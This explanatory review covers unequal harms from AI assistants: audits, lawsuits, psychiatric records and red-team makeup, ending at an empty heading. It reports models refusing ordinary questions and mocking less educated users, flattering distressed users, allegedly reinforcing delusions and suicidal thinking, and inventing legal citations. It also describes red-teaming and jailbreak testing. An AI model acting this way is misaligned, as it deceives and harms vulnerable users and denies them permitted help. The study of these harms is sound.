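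Much of the failure came from participants passing over correct suggestions, which is the opposite of over-reliance. But accepting bad advice was also a danger. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in similar words. One got advice from the model to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. Someone might follow the second piece of advice unless they knew that a sudden, terrible headache can be an emergency.

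Whether an assistant harms someone also depends on what they would have done without it. The trial's comparison is realistic for people who ask a chatbot because they can't afford a doctor, since they would often search the web otherwise. The results suggest that using a chatbot instead makes little difference to how well they decide what to do. Someone who would otherwise have phoned a doctor could lose much more, but the trial had no group that phoned a doctor.

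The participants were also healthy people working from a script. A real patient can answer a follow-up question about where it hurts, but may be too frightened or ill to type a careful description.

The three models date from 2024, and current ones are far more capable. Better medical knowledge alone would do little to help models name conditions, since the 2024 models were already right 95% of the time, but it could help more with choosing a course of action, where they were right only 56% of the time. Less knowledgeable users would benefit most from a model that asks about symptoms they didn't think to mention.

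## Audits of whether assistants treat some users worse

In 2024, Claude 3 Opus, then one of the leading models, answered science questions far less accurately when the user appeared to be a foreigner with little education. Audits of newer models have had less clear results on how race or gender affects answers, because the findings depend on how researchers signal the user's identity. The evidence is stronger that assistants become more sycophantic when a user seems lonely or distressed.

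### One question, two users

Researchers ask a model the same question but change who appears to be asking, using a short biography, a first name, a dialect or mistakes in English. They repeat the comparison over hundreds of questions because a model's answers also vary by chance.

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) compared answers to questions sent alone with answers to the same questions sent after a biography of the user. Claude correctly answered a question about which day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs on when it was sent alone. When the question followed a biography of a man from a Russian village who had little schooling and liked fishing and old cars, Claude declined to answer. It called ovulation a personal medical matter to discuss with a doctor and suggested a subject closer to his interests.

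This pair shows a difference in Claude's responses but not its cause, which might have been the man's nationality, schooling, sex or imperfect English, or just the presence of a biography. To isolate schooling, the researchers also wrote pairs of biographies with the same hobbies and nearly the same wording, in which only the level of education differed.

### Education and nationality

The MIT researchers tested three models on 1,000 science exam questions (SciQ) and 817 questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). All were multiple choice. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the closely matched biographies, counting refusals as incorrect.

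| Model and test | No biography | American, more educated | American, less educated | Iranian, more educated | Iranian, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, science | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus, misconceptions | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4, science | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| GPT-4, misconceptions | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
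| Llama 3 8B, science | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, misconceptions | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |

Claude's science score was about 25 points lower for the less educated Iranian user than for the educated one, but only about 2 points lower for the less educated American. It scored as well for an educated Iranian as for an educated American, so the large drop appeared only when the user was both Iranian and less educated. GPT-4 showed no significant differences in this test. In another test, its science score fell by about 2 or 3 points with less educated users from the United States, Iran and China.

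Every biography lowered Llama's science score by at least 11 points, and the score was lower for the educated American than for the less educated one. Most of the loss therefore came from having any biography in the prompt. Someone who compared only the less educated users with the empty prompt would have mistaken this loss for prejudice.

Refusals followed a similar pattern. Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when no user biography was given and 3.0% for less educated Americans. GPT-4 almost never refused, and Llama refused fewer than 2% of questions from every group.

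Poole-Dayan and colleagues also found condescending or mocking language in 44% of Claude's refusals to less educated users, compared with under 1% for educated ones. Some of these answers look like role play. When "Jimmy", a Texan who mends cars and carves wood, asked a biology question, Claude apologised in a Texan drawl that its own expertise was in "automotive repair and wood whittlin'", apparently answering as Jimmy. The prompt placed the biography directly before the question without explaining its purpose, so Claude may have taken it as a part to play. An assistant that stores the same facts in a labelled memory might not make that mistake. The researchers say their invented biographies are caricatures and may exaggerate the results.

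All three models date from 2023 or 2024, and their developers have since replaced them. The closest follow-up on newer models used a different design, so it doesn't show whether the education gap persists. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 to complete sentences taken from Wikipedia. In some prompts the user said he was a Black, White or Singaporean man, and in others the instruction was written in African American or Singaporean English.

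Qwen did not refuse any user. Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to leave the task undone for a user who said he was Black than for one who said he was White. Only 38 of 1,743 such failures were outright refusals, and the rest were evasions such as asking for the full prompt. Gemma evaded the task 630 times out of about 2,200 for the stated Black user, about 420 times on average for the other two stated identities, and 95 times when the prompt gave no identity. As with Llama, most of the increase came from adding a biography of any kind. Gemma evaded prompts in African American English 116 times, barely more than with no stated identity, but its answers to them were slightly more negative in tone than its answers to the stated Black user.

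### Dialect

Models rate people poorly when they write in African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave 12 versions of older models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, pairs of tweets with the same meaning. For example, one tweet might begin "I be so happy when I wake up" and the other "I am so happy when I wake up". Without mentioning race, the researchers measured which adjectives, jobs and verdicts each model associated with the writer.

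The models linked African American English with words such as "lazy" and "dirty" and with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a text the defendant had written, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. Among defendants who had committed murder, they sentenced 27.7% of those who used African American English to death, compared with 22.8% of those who used standard English. When the researchers asked the models directly about African Americans, the newer ones gave flattering descriptions. Training on human feedback had improved these open statements without significantly changing the hidden associations.

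More recent models show the same prejudice. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) reports that all 19 models tested, from nine organisations, rated writing in African American English as less professional and its writers as less educated. Sixteen of the 19 also rated the writers as less intelligent, and the difference was statistically significant in 11. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), all six models tested were more likely to continue a passage of African American English in standard English than in African American English.

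A model that describes a writer unfavourably could still give that writer good answers. These studies asked models to rate or continue text, so they are strong evidence about a model that screens job applications but weak evidence about one that answers questions about chest pain. The Gemma result suggests that unfavourable descriptions don't always come with worse answers, since the dialect barely affected whether the model did what the user asked.

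### Names

OpenAI's audit of ChatGPT, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), came closer to ordinary use because it drew on real chats. ChatGPT can store a user's name, so the researchers took the first messages of these chats and generated new answers as if the user had a different name. A language model then compared the answers. The audit covered six OpenAI models and millions of chats.

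The researchers found no significant differences in answer quality, such as accuracy or clarity, between typically male and female names, or between White-sounding names and Asian-, Black- or Hispanic-sounding ones.

The researchers looked separately for harmful stereotypes. For example, if a user asks for "ECE" projects, which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering, and ChatGPT tends to suggest classroom activities to women and circuits to men, that counts as a harmful gender stereotype. Across random English prompts, such stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of response pairs. The rate was higher for open-ended tasks and exceeded 2% when the older GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote stories, but every other model averaged under 1% on every task. Rates were generally lower still for racial stereotypes, though human raters agreed less closely with the language model's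 ratings for race than for gender.

This is good evidence that a name alone made little difference to ChatGPT's responses in 2024. It is weaker evidence of how ChatGPT treated the people who have those names because, as the researchers point out, changing only the name can't reveal bias triggered by how different groups write or what they ask about. Outsiders also can't repeat the audit exactly, because the chats are private.

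### The sign can matter more than the group

Each of these audits relied on one or two signs of identity, on the assumption that a Black-sounding name, a dialect and a stated race would all reveal the same bias. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues tested that assumption with 14.8 million prompts in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026). They asked GPT-5.2 and two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, for advice on health, salaries and the law, using questions whose right answers did not depend on race or gender. One prompt described two days of unexplained weight loss and asked whether to see a doctor.

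One audit signalled race in four ways: a first name, African American English, an earlier conversation, and a note stating the user's race. It compared how three models treated Black and White users across three kinds of advice, making nine comparisons. In eight of them, at least one signal made the model appear to favour Black users while another made it appear to favour White users, by more than chance would explain. An audit that used a single signal would have disagreed with the majority of signals about the direction of racial bias 32% of the time.

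The way researchers signalled identity also changed the models' answers more than the identity did. Changes in the answers correlated at about 0.98 between Black and White users when researchers signalled race in the same way, but at only about 0.66 between users of the same race when they signalled it in different ways.

One reason is that models seldom recognise subtle signs of a user's race. The researchers asked the models to guess the user's race, and the table shows how often the models correctly identified a Black user.

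| Sign | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Race stated in a note | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| African American English | 9.7% | 14.5% |
| First name (three lists of names) | 8.6–35.6% | 4.7–11.2% |
| An earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% |

A stated identity can therefore greatly exaggerate the bias that ordinary users face. Suppose a model gives answers that are 10 points less accurate to anyone it takes to be Black, and treats everyone else alike. The average loss for Black users is

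share recognised × loss when recognised

If users lost 10 points whenever the model recognized their race, then at GPT-5.2's recognition rates the average loss would be about 9.9 points in an audit that stated the user's race (0.993 × 10), but about 1 point for people who revealed their race only through dialect (0.097 × 10).

The calculation fails if wording affects the answers directly, and it can. OLMo 2 never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect changed its advice more than the other models'. Readability also predicted the answers in all nine combinations of model and advice. A dialect audit may therefore be measuring how models react to sentence structure, though dialect speakers get different answers either way.

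For GPT-5.2, the most capable of the three models, neither the race the researchers signalled nor the race the model guessed significantly predicted its health or legal advice after adjustment for readability. Guessed race did predict its salary suggestions. Every answer was a yes, a no or a number, so the study could not detect differences in tone or explanation.

A model's reasoning can also refer to a user's identity when its answer doesn't. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026), an audit of programming help, found that models mentioned the user's nationality about 22 percentage points more often in their reasoning than in their final answers. These mentions don't prove that the code was worse.

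### Who gets flattered

Users' emotional state has affected sycophancy more consistently than race or gender has affected advice. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same forum posts twice, first asking for comment on the narrator's behaviour as if a stranger had written the post, then sending it as the user's own message. In one post, a juror recognised the defendant as someone who had been unpleasant at college, kept quiet about it, and pushed for a conviction. One model called this "highly unethical" in a stranger but told the user only that it might have been better to disclose the connection. When the researchers added that the user had been feeling sad, the model said it was understandable to feel some satisfaction.

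Claude withheld the criticism from the user in 28% of the posts whose narrators it had judged to be in the wrong, compared with 41% for GPT-5 and 46% for Llama 3.3. These figures probably overstate flattery somewhat, because the second version of the prompt didn't ask for an evaluation, and a model might leave out its verdict for that reason.

The comparisons between emotions avoid that problem because the request stayed the same. Telling the models that the user was lonely made them withhold criticism 12.9 percentage points more often on average. The increase was 10.3 points for distress and 7.8 for joy. Joy had more than half the effect of loneliness, so the models were partly reacting to emotional information of any kind.

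The effect varied by model. Gemini 2.5 Flash withheld criticism 17 to 25 percentage points more often, depending on the user's emotion, while Claude and Llama changed least. But when users mentioned their distress in the conversation, rather than researchers describing it in the system's instructions, Claude's rate of withholding criticism rose by 16 percentage points.

Models often avoided taking a position instead of agreeing. When told that the user was distressed, GPT-4o did so 58 percentage points more often on opinions it had otherwise disagreed with. That figure comes from only about 38 posts, but evasion was common across the models. Someone who asks whether she was unfair to her sister may get several kind paragraphs but no answer, and could easily take them as approval.

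These results suggest that lonely people could suffer more harm each time they use an assistant, even if flattery affects them no more than it affects anyone else, because the assistant would flatter them more. But the researchers tested single replies, not months of conversation.

Training a model to be warmer may add to the problem. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that warm versions of models had error rates 11 percentage points higher than the originals when users stated a false belief. The gap rose only slightly, to 12.1 points, when the user also expressed an emotion.

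The evidence on gender is less direct. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a test of social sycophancy that uses posts from the same forum, reports that models more often wrongly excused writers who mentioned a husband or boyfriend than those who mentioned a wife or girlfriend. Human readers had a similar but weaker leaning. However, the two groups of posts described different conflicts, so the gap could partly reflect what the writers had done.

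In the human choices that Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded, people preferred the more agreeable answer more strongly when the user seemed less open to disagreement. Training on those choices could therefore teach a model to flatter users who sound sure of themselves.

### How people of different classes phrase their questions

Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2025), in *The AI Gap*, collected real prompts from people who placed themselves on a ten-step social ladder. The researchers called the bottom three steps lower class and the top three upper class.

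Lower-class participants wrote prompts averaging 27.0 words, compared with 18.4 for upper-class participants. Their vocabulary was slightly more concrete (2.66 versus 2.57 on a scale from 1 to 5). According to the paper's summary, they were also more likely to write "hello" and "thank you", but this difference was not statistically significant in the full results.

Lower-class and upper-class participants differed more visibly in what they asked about. One lower-class participant asked for "the best way to reduce my debt", while an upper-class one asked "how long should I invest for?" A simple program that looked only at which words appeared could guess people's class better than chance, though not reliably. A language model might therefore also infer class from wording.

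The study didn't test whether anyone got worse answers. Longer prompts could help if the extra words describe the person's situation. Tonneau and colleagues' figures suggest that phrasing alone has little effect on a strong model's simple advice. Each extra school grade of reading difficulty changed GPT-5.2's chance of answering yes by about half a percentage point for health questions and 0.2 points for legal ones.

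Class differences in what people use chatbots for may matter more than differences in phrasing. Bassignana and colleagues note that maths, summarising and other tasks more common among upper-class participants have checkable answers, so they suit standard tests of model quality. Developers could more easily overlook poor answers in open-ended chat and brainstorming, which were more common among lower-class participants.

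The prompts are public, so researchers could run them through current assistants and grade the answers. They could separate the effect of wording from the effect of topic by having people from each class ask about the same problem in their own words.

### Memory and consumer apps

An assistant can also have more information about a person than a single prompt reveals. Someone who never states her income may have spent a year asking about overdue rent, night shifts and food banks. The earlier conversations in Tonneau and colleagues' test revealed little about race, but they were far shorter than a year of questions.

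*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that stored user profiles often increased models' agreement with users, but not in Llama 4 Scout, perhaps because it was poor at building the profiles. Information about users didn't increase sycophancy in GPT 5.1 either.

When memory does have an effect, the user's identity may not be the main reason. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that models also agreed inappropriately more often after being given someone else's personal conversation, while a long analytical text slightly reduced agreement. People who confide in an assistant may therefore get more inappropriate agreement than people who use it for spreadsheets, whatever their ethnicity or income.

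The audits may also understate flattery because researchers usually test models through an API, the interface for developers, rather than the apps most people use. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, sent four models the same descriptions of personal conflicts by both routes. They measured four kinds of social sycophancy, such as softening deserved criticism or siding with whichever party was asking.

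| Model | Sycophantic through the API | Sycophantic in the app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

The apps were more sycophantic than the APIs for every model except DeepSeek. Some of the behaviour counted as sycophantic, such as validating a person's feelings, can be appropriate, so the gaps between app and API are more informative than the totals. Klem and Peters worry about a two-tier system in which people with technical skills get franker answers. But few people of any income use an API for personal advice, so the difference probably matters more for audits than for inequality between users. Poole-Dayan and colleagues and Tonneau and colleagues both used APIs, so neither study can establish how the apps treat the same people.

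## Clinical reports, lawsuits and court records

Families have blamed AI assistants for suicides, a killing and deaths after medical advice, but by late October 2026 no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. These cases can't show which groups suffer most, because a victim's age, health and family all affect whether anyone records what happened. Court records do suggest a social gradient in a less serious harm, legal filings that cite invented cases. In the United States, most of these filings come from people without a lawyer.

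### Suits against Character.AI

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company that makes Character.AI, its two founders and Google, alleging that the app had caused the death of her 14-year-old son. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a review of court records on an app maker's website, reports that the defendants argued that the constitutional right to free speech barred all her claims. They also argued that product-liability law did not apply because the app was not a product. Google added that it had neither made nor distributed the app.

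In May 2025, the judge let most of the claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects, such as an alleged lack of age checks, but not for claims about ideas expressed in conversations. She also declined to rule, at that stage, that a chatbot's output is speech. No court has decided whether the allegations were true, and none will now, because the parties settled. Garcia permanently dropped her suit in October 2026. Three other families' suits ended the same month, including one from Colorado about a 13-year-old.

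Character.ai filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, reports that it had struggled for revenue and faced lawsuits. Kentucky's attorney general has also sued the company, alleging that its chatbots encouraged users to starve and harm themselves. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, notes that the conversations date from 2025 and that the company has since added safety measures. Oberoi could not reproduce the behaviour.

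### Suits against OpenAI

The suits against OpenAI are more numerous and involve more adults. In February 2026, a judge ordered that 12 of them be handled together. San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) contains the order and the plaintiffs' summaries of the first eight suits. By December there were 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

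| Person in the first eight suits | Age | Alleged outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine | 16 | Death |
| Amaurie Lacey | 17 | Death |
| Zane Shamblin | 23 | Death |
| Joshua Enneking | 26 or 32 (the filing gives both) | Death |
| Joe Ceccanti | 48 | Death |
| Jacob Irwin | 30 | Delusions and suicidal thoughts |
| Hannah Madden | 32 | Delusions and suicidal thoughts |
| Allan Brooks | 48 | Delusions |

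All eight suits concern GPT-4o and harms in or after April 2025. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT made people dependent by remembering intimate details, imitating human empathy, flattering them and being available at all hours. Fortune (2025) reports that the seven suits filed in November 2025 also claim OpenAI released the model despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. The summaries attribute "AI-related delusional disorder" to all eight people, which looks like the lawyers' shared theory rather than eight separate diagnoses.

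All five people who died in these eight cases were male, but this is weak evidence that ChatGPT is more dangerous to men. About four in five Americans who die by suicide are men, so five randomly chosen suicides would all be male about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Later suits include one from a mother whose daughter turned to the chatbot on the night of her suicide, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026).

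The people in the later suits differ widely in their mental health. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents many of the plaintiffs, describes Mathias Habib, who died at 15, as healthy with "no history of mental health issues". His father told KQED that ChatGPT had convinced his son that good people were bound to suffer (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 2026). Carroll (2026), in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*, describes a plaintiff with bipolar disorder who says the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking.

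Delusions can also endanger people who never used the assistant. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his 83-year-old mother and then himself. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified his paranoia and helped direct it at her, according to Fortune (2025).

Other suits allege over-reliance on ChatGPT's medical advice. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a woman who died after ChatGPT allegedly gave her a plan for reducing her anti-seizure medication. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a pastor says ChatGPT's advice led him to put off seeing a doctor until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs. Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use* (2026) reports on a 19-year-old student who died of an accidental overdose. The pastor and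 the woman with epilepsy both seem to have had some access to medical care, since he says he delayed it and she was already on medication. People who have a doctor can still come to harm if they follow the chatbot instead.

OpenAI's arguments in court have so far been more about its legal duties and procedure than about what ChatGPT did to any user. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a related suit over a shooting at Florida State University, the company argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. OpenAI also asked a federal court to dismiss a suit by Soelberg's estate because of the separate case in a California state court. The judge refused in April 2026, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

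State governments are suing on different grounds. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. The eight states mainly accuse the company of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI tried to make users dependent. Because these claims are largely about what the company told the public, the states might win without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

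### Psychiatric records

Psychiatrists at Aarhus University in Denmark searched one region's psychiatric records, covering about 54,000 patients, for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings, and found 181 mentions, according to Futurism. The notes on 38 patients described chatbot use that may have harmed their mental health, most often by worsening or entrenching delusions. Other notes described mania, suicidal thoughts, self-harm, disordered eating and obsessive-compulsive symptoms.

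The notes don't show that harm was much more common than help. They record 38 cases of these harms and 32 in which chatbots eased loneliness, which Fortune (2026) describes as "only 32 documented cases". Staff may also have been more likely to write down a chatbot's part in a psychotic episode than a patient's remark that it had kept her company.

The figure of 38 in 54,000 (0.07%) does not measure how often chatbots harm psychiatric patients. PsyPost points out that doctors did not routinely ask about chatbots, and that some patients might have got worse anyway. The number of worrying notes rose over time, but the lead researcher, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, says in Aarhus University's *New research* that part of the increase is probably due to staff knowing more about the technology. He thinks many more cases went undetected.

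The harm seemed especially common among patients prone to delusions or mania, which fits the hypothesis that individual circumstances explain most of the differences in harm. But the search covered only psychiatric patients, so it can't show how much more vulnerable they are than other people. It also did not establish how many patients with each diagnosis used chatbots.

Single case reports describe the course of an illness in more detail. In one, a young man first asked ChatGPT for advice on self-development. Over eight weeks of intense use, he became convinced that he belonged to an international resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT repeatedly supported these beliefs. He contacted several politicians and eventually agreed to enter a psychiatric ward. Heavy use may have caused his mania, but mania can also make people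 talk and write far more than usual, so some of the use may have been a symptom.

Conversation logs could help separate these explanations because they show what the assistant wrote and when. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study, used logs to examine such episodes. A log can show whether the user or the assistant first raised a false belief and whether the assistant ever challenged it, but not how the same person would have fared without the assistant. People who still believe what a chatbot told them also have little reason to report a delusion, so collections of logs may miss the most persistent cases.

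### Invented citations

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public list of court decisions about material that an AI made up, usually citations to cases that don't exist. His list has grown quickly:

| Date | Worldwide | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Around the end of 2025 (Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*) | 712 | – |
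| June 2026 (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026)) | 1,600 | 1,116 |
| October 2026 (Vaquill (2026)) | 2,184 | 1,492 |

Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who analysed the list in October 2025, found that people representing themselves accounted for most of the American cases. In a passage that Willison quotes, she links this to the cost of lawyers, which leaves people depending on free or cheap AI tools.

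Lawyers also appear to be in the minority in a later count. In February 2026, a federal appeals court noted that the list included 239 American cases involving lawyers, according to eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026). American cases have made up about 69% of the worldwide total in 2026. At that share, about 490 of the 712 cases listed at the end of 2025 would be American, and 239 is 49% of 490. Because the list kept growing until February, the lawyers' true share was probably lower.

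Self-represented people therefore seem to bear more of this harm, but perhaps only because they file more documents written with AI. To compare the risk per document, researchers would need to know how many such documents each group files.

The harm can also be more personal for people without a lawyer, because the case is their own. In an Israeli decision listed in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the court denied a motion from self-represented plaintiffs whose filing contained false quotations. A lawyer's mistakes can hurt clients too. Of the lawyers' cases that Pfefferkorn analysed for Stanford CIS (2025), 56% involved the plaintiff's lawyer and 31% the defendant's.

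An error reaches the list only if someone notices it and a judge writes about it. A landlord's lawyer may well check the cases a tenant cites, but two neighbours without lawyers in a fence dispute probably won't check each other's. Charlotin also relies partly on readers to send him cases, and a law firm's mistake may attract more attention than a tenant's. These differences in detection and reporting could make self-represented people look more or less prone to error than they are.

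### Who is missing from the records

Lawsuits and clinical reports have no denominator, because they leave out users who came to no harm. The plaintiffs' petition in the San Francisco cases put ChatGPT's weekly American users at 67.7 million in August 2025. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If users died at that rate and ChatGPT had no effect on them, the number of suicides among them would be

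67,700,000 × 14 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 9,500 a year

Some of those people would have confided in ChatGPT shortly before they died. Their conversations could seem to implicate ChatGPT even if they would have died anyway. But if ChatGPT raised the risk by 1%, it would cause about 95 extra deaths a year, nearly three times the number of suits now in the San Francisco proceedings, and nobody could distinguish them from the other 9,500 by reading case files. Court records would also not include the roughly 95 people saved each year if ChatGPT instead lowered the risk by 1%.

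The people in these records may also be unlike other victims. If one group's cases are more likely to become lawsuits, its share of the lawsuits will exceed its share of the victims:

odds among lawsuits = odds among victims × relative chance of a lawsuit

The figures below are invented, but they show how much this could matter. The relative chance compares members of each group with everyone else.

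| Group | Share of victims | Relative chance of a lawsuit | Share of lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | 10% | 5 times | 36% |
| Previously mentally ill | 60% | half | 43% |
| No close family | 30% | one-fifth | 8% |
| Richest third | 33% | twice | 50% |

Lawsuits probably make victims look younger than they are. A teenager usually has parents who notice a change, can search his phone if he dies, and have standing to sue. Lawyers can also argue that a company owed children special protection. If a 60-year-old living alone becomes deluded, his relatives may attribute it to dementia and never look at his conversations with the assistant. For harms short of death, lawsuits could instead make victims look older, since teenagers often hide what they do online.

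Psychiatric records probably overstate how many victims were previously ill, while lawsuits probably understate it. Everyone in the Danish records was already a patient, so all the victims there appear to have been previously ill. In a lawsuit, the company can blame an earlier illness for the outcome, so plaintiffs' lawyers have a reason to prefer healthy clients and to emphasise their health, as they did for Habib. Some still represent people with serious illnesses, including the man with bipolar disorder.

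The effect on victims' apparent income is harder to predict. American injury lawyers often work for a share of any award, so poor families can sue, but compensation for a death may depend partly on lost earnings, which makes a high earner's case worth more. Uninsured Americans are about twice as likely as insured ones to ask AI about mental health, yet they are less likely to reach a psychiatrist who might write up their case. Both factors would make American victims look richer than they are. Danish records could make victims look poorer than they are, because severe mental illness makes it hard to keep a job, so patients of a public psychiatric service tend to be poorer than other people.

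The most serious gap may concern isolated people. Most wrongful-death suits need a relative willing to spend years in court, and someone with no close family is unlikely to have one. If isolation makes people more vulnerable to assistants, lawsuits are least likely to include those at greatest risk.

Coroners could remove some of these filters by checking the chatbot use of everyone in a district who died by suicide, whether or not a family complained. They would also need to record income, ethnicity and living arrangements, and compare the dead with similar people who were still alive. Even then, heavier use among the dead would not prove that the assistant caused the deaths, since people may have turned to it because they were already suicidal.

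## Who red-teams and rates the models

AI developers publish much more about what their testers do than about who those testers are. The most detailed early record covers a team that Anthropic recruited in 2022. Of the people surveyed, 82% were White and none was under 25. Recent system cards, which developers publish to describe a new model's abilities and safety, mostly describe testers by job and expertise. Recruiting testers who resemble the population would improve some judgements but would be a slow way to find the few people an assistant seriously harms.

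### Anthropic's 2022 red team

Red-teaming means trying to make a model behave badly in order to find its faults. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic paid 324 American crowdworkers, people who do small tasks online, to attack its early models. The workers chose their own topics. At each turn the model gave two answers, and the worker picked the more harmful one. Anthropic trained a reward model on these choices and used it to make its assistants safer. The researchers let the workers decide what counted as harmful, so the workers' opinions fed directly into training.

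Only 115 of the workers answered a demographic survey, which didn't cover income. Two respondents were 65 or over. One was Hispanic, while a group that matched American adults would have had about 20. About two-thirds had a degree, compared with a third of Americans.

Even these figures are a poor guide to whose judgement mattered, because about 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers couldn't match responses to attacks. If those 50 workers had the same ethnic mix as the survey respondents, about four would have been Black and most likely none Hispanic.

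The instructions also steered workers away from behavioural harm by asking them to make the assistant say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". In a sample of 1,000 attacks, the most common subjects were discrimination, hate speech, violence, unethical behaviour such as lying, and bullying. Self-harm was among the rarer ones. A worker who got the assistant to praise a foolish plan would probably not have considered it a successful attack.

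### What testers do now

Anthropic still uses crowdworkers to choose between answers, evaluate safety and attack the model, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The card's paragraph on crowdworkers covers their pay and working conditions, but not their number, age, ethnicity, income or country. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has the same paragraph.

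Developers' own staff do much of the testing. Anthropic's policy specialists write the descriptions of users for simulated conversations and review the transcripts. At OpenAI, experienced model designers talk to each new model to judge how it feels to use. Specialist teams at Google, from outside the group that built the model, look for weaknesses. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) doesn't give the size of these teams or describe their members' backgrounds. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of 17 people in or close to red-teaming in China, found that more than half had less than a year's experience in the work.

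Outside experts concentrate on deliberate misuse. More than 400 external testers and experts spent over 9,000 hours examining GPT-5, or about 22 hours each, according to OpenAI figures quoted by CyberScoop. Their priorities included violent attacks, biological weapons and ways around the model's safeguards. For Claude Opus 5, one contractor spent about 100 hours attacking the safeguards against hacking and another spent about 16. Government testers have a similar focus. The UK AI Security Institute tested Opus 5 for hacking ability and for alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its developers intend).

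*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) suggests varying a team's professions, education, gender, age, location and languages. Its examples don't include income, illness or heavy chatbot use. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) lists red-teamers by name, but names don't show whether someone is lonely or talks to an assistant every night. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the sections on safe answers and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) draw on human red-teaming but don't describe the red-teamers.

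OpenAI says that in 2025 more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped with its work on users in distress. They wrote ideal answers, rated the safety of the models' answers and advised on policy. They came from a network of nearly 300 clinicians who had practised in 60 countries. By a later count, more than 260 physicians in 26 specialties had reviewed over 700,000 example answers for OpenAI, or roughly 2,700 each. Clinicians know best the patients they see, though, and people who turn to AI because they lack insurance are less likely to be among them.

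Ordinary users also shape models by clicking thumbs up or down and choosing between pairs of answers. These users decide for themselves whether to give feedback, and nobody selects them to represent a wider population. Someone who sends 100 messages a day also has far more chances to give feedback than someone who sends two.

### How testers compare with heavy users

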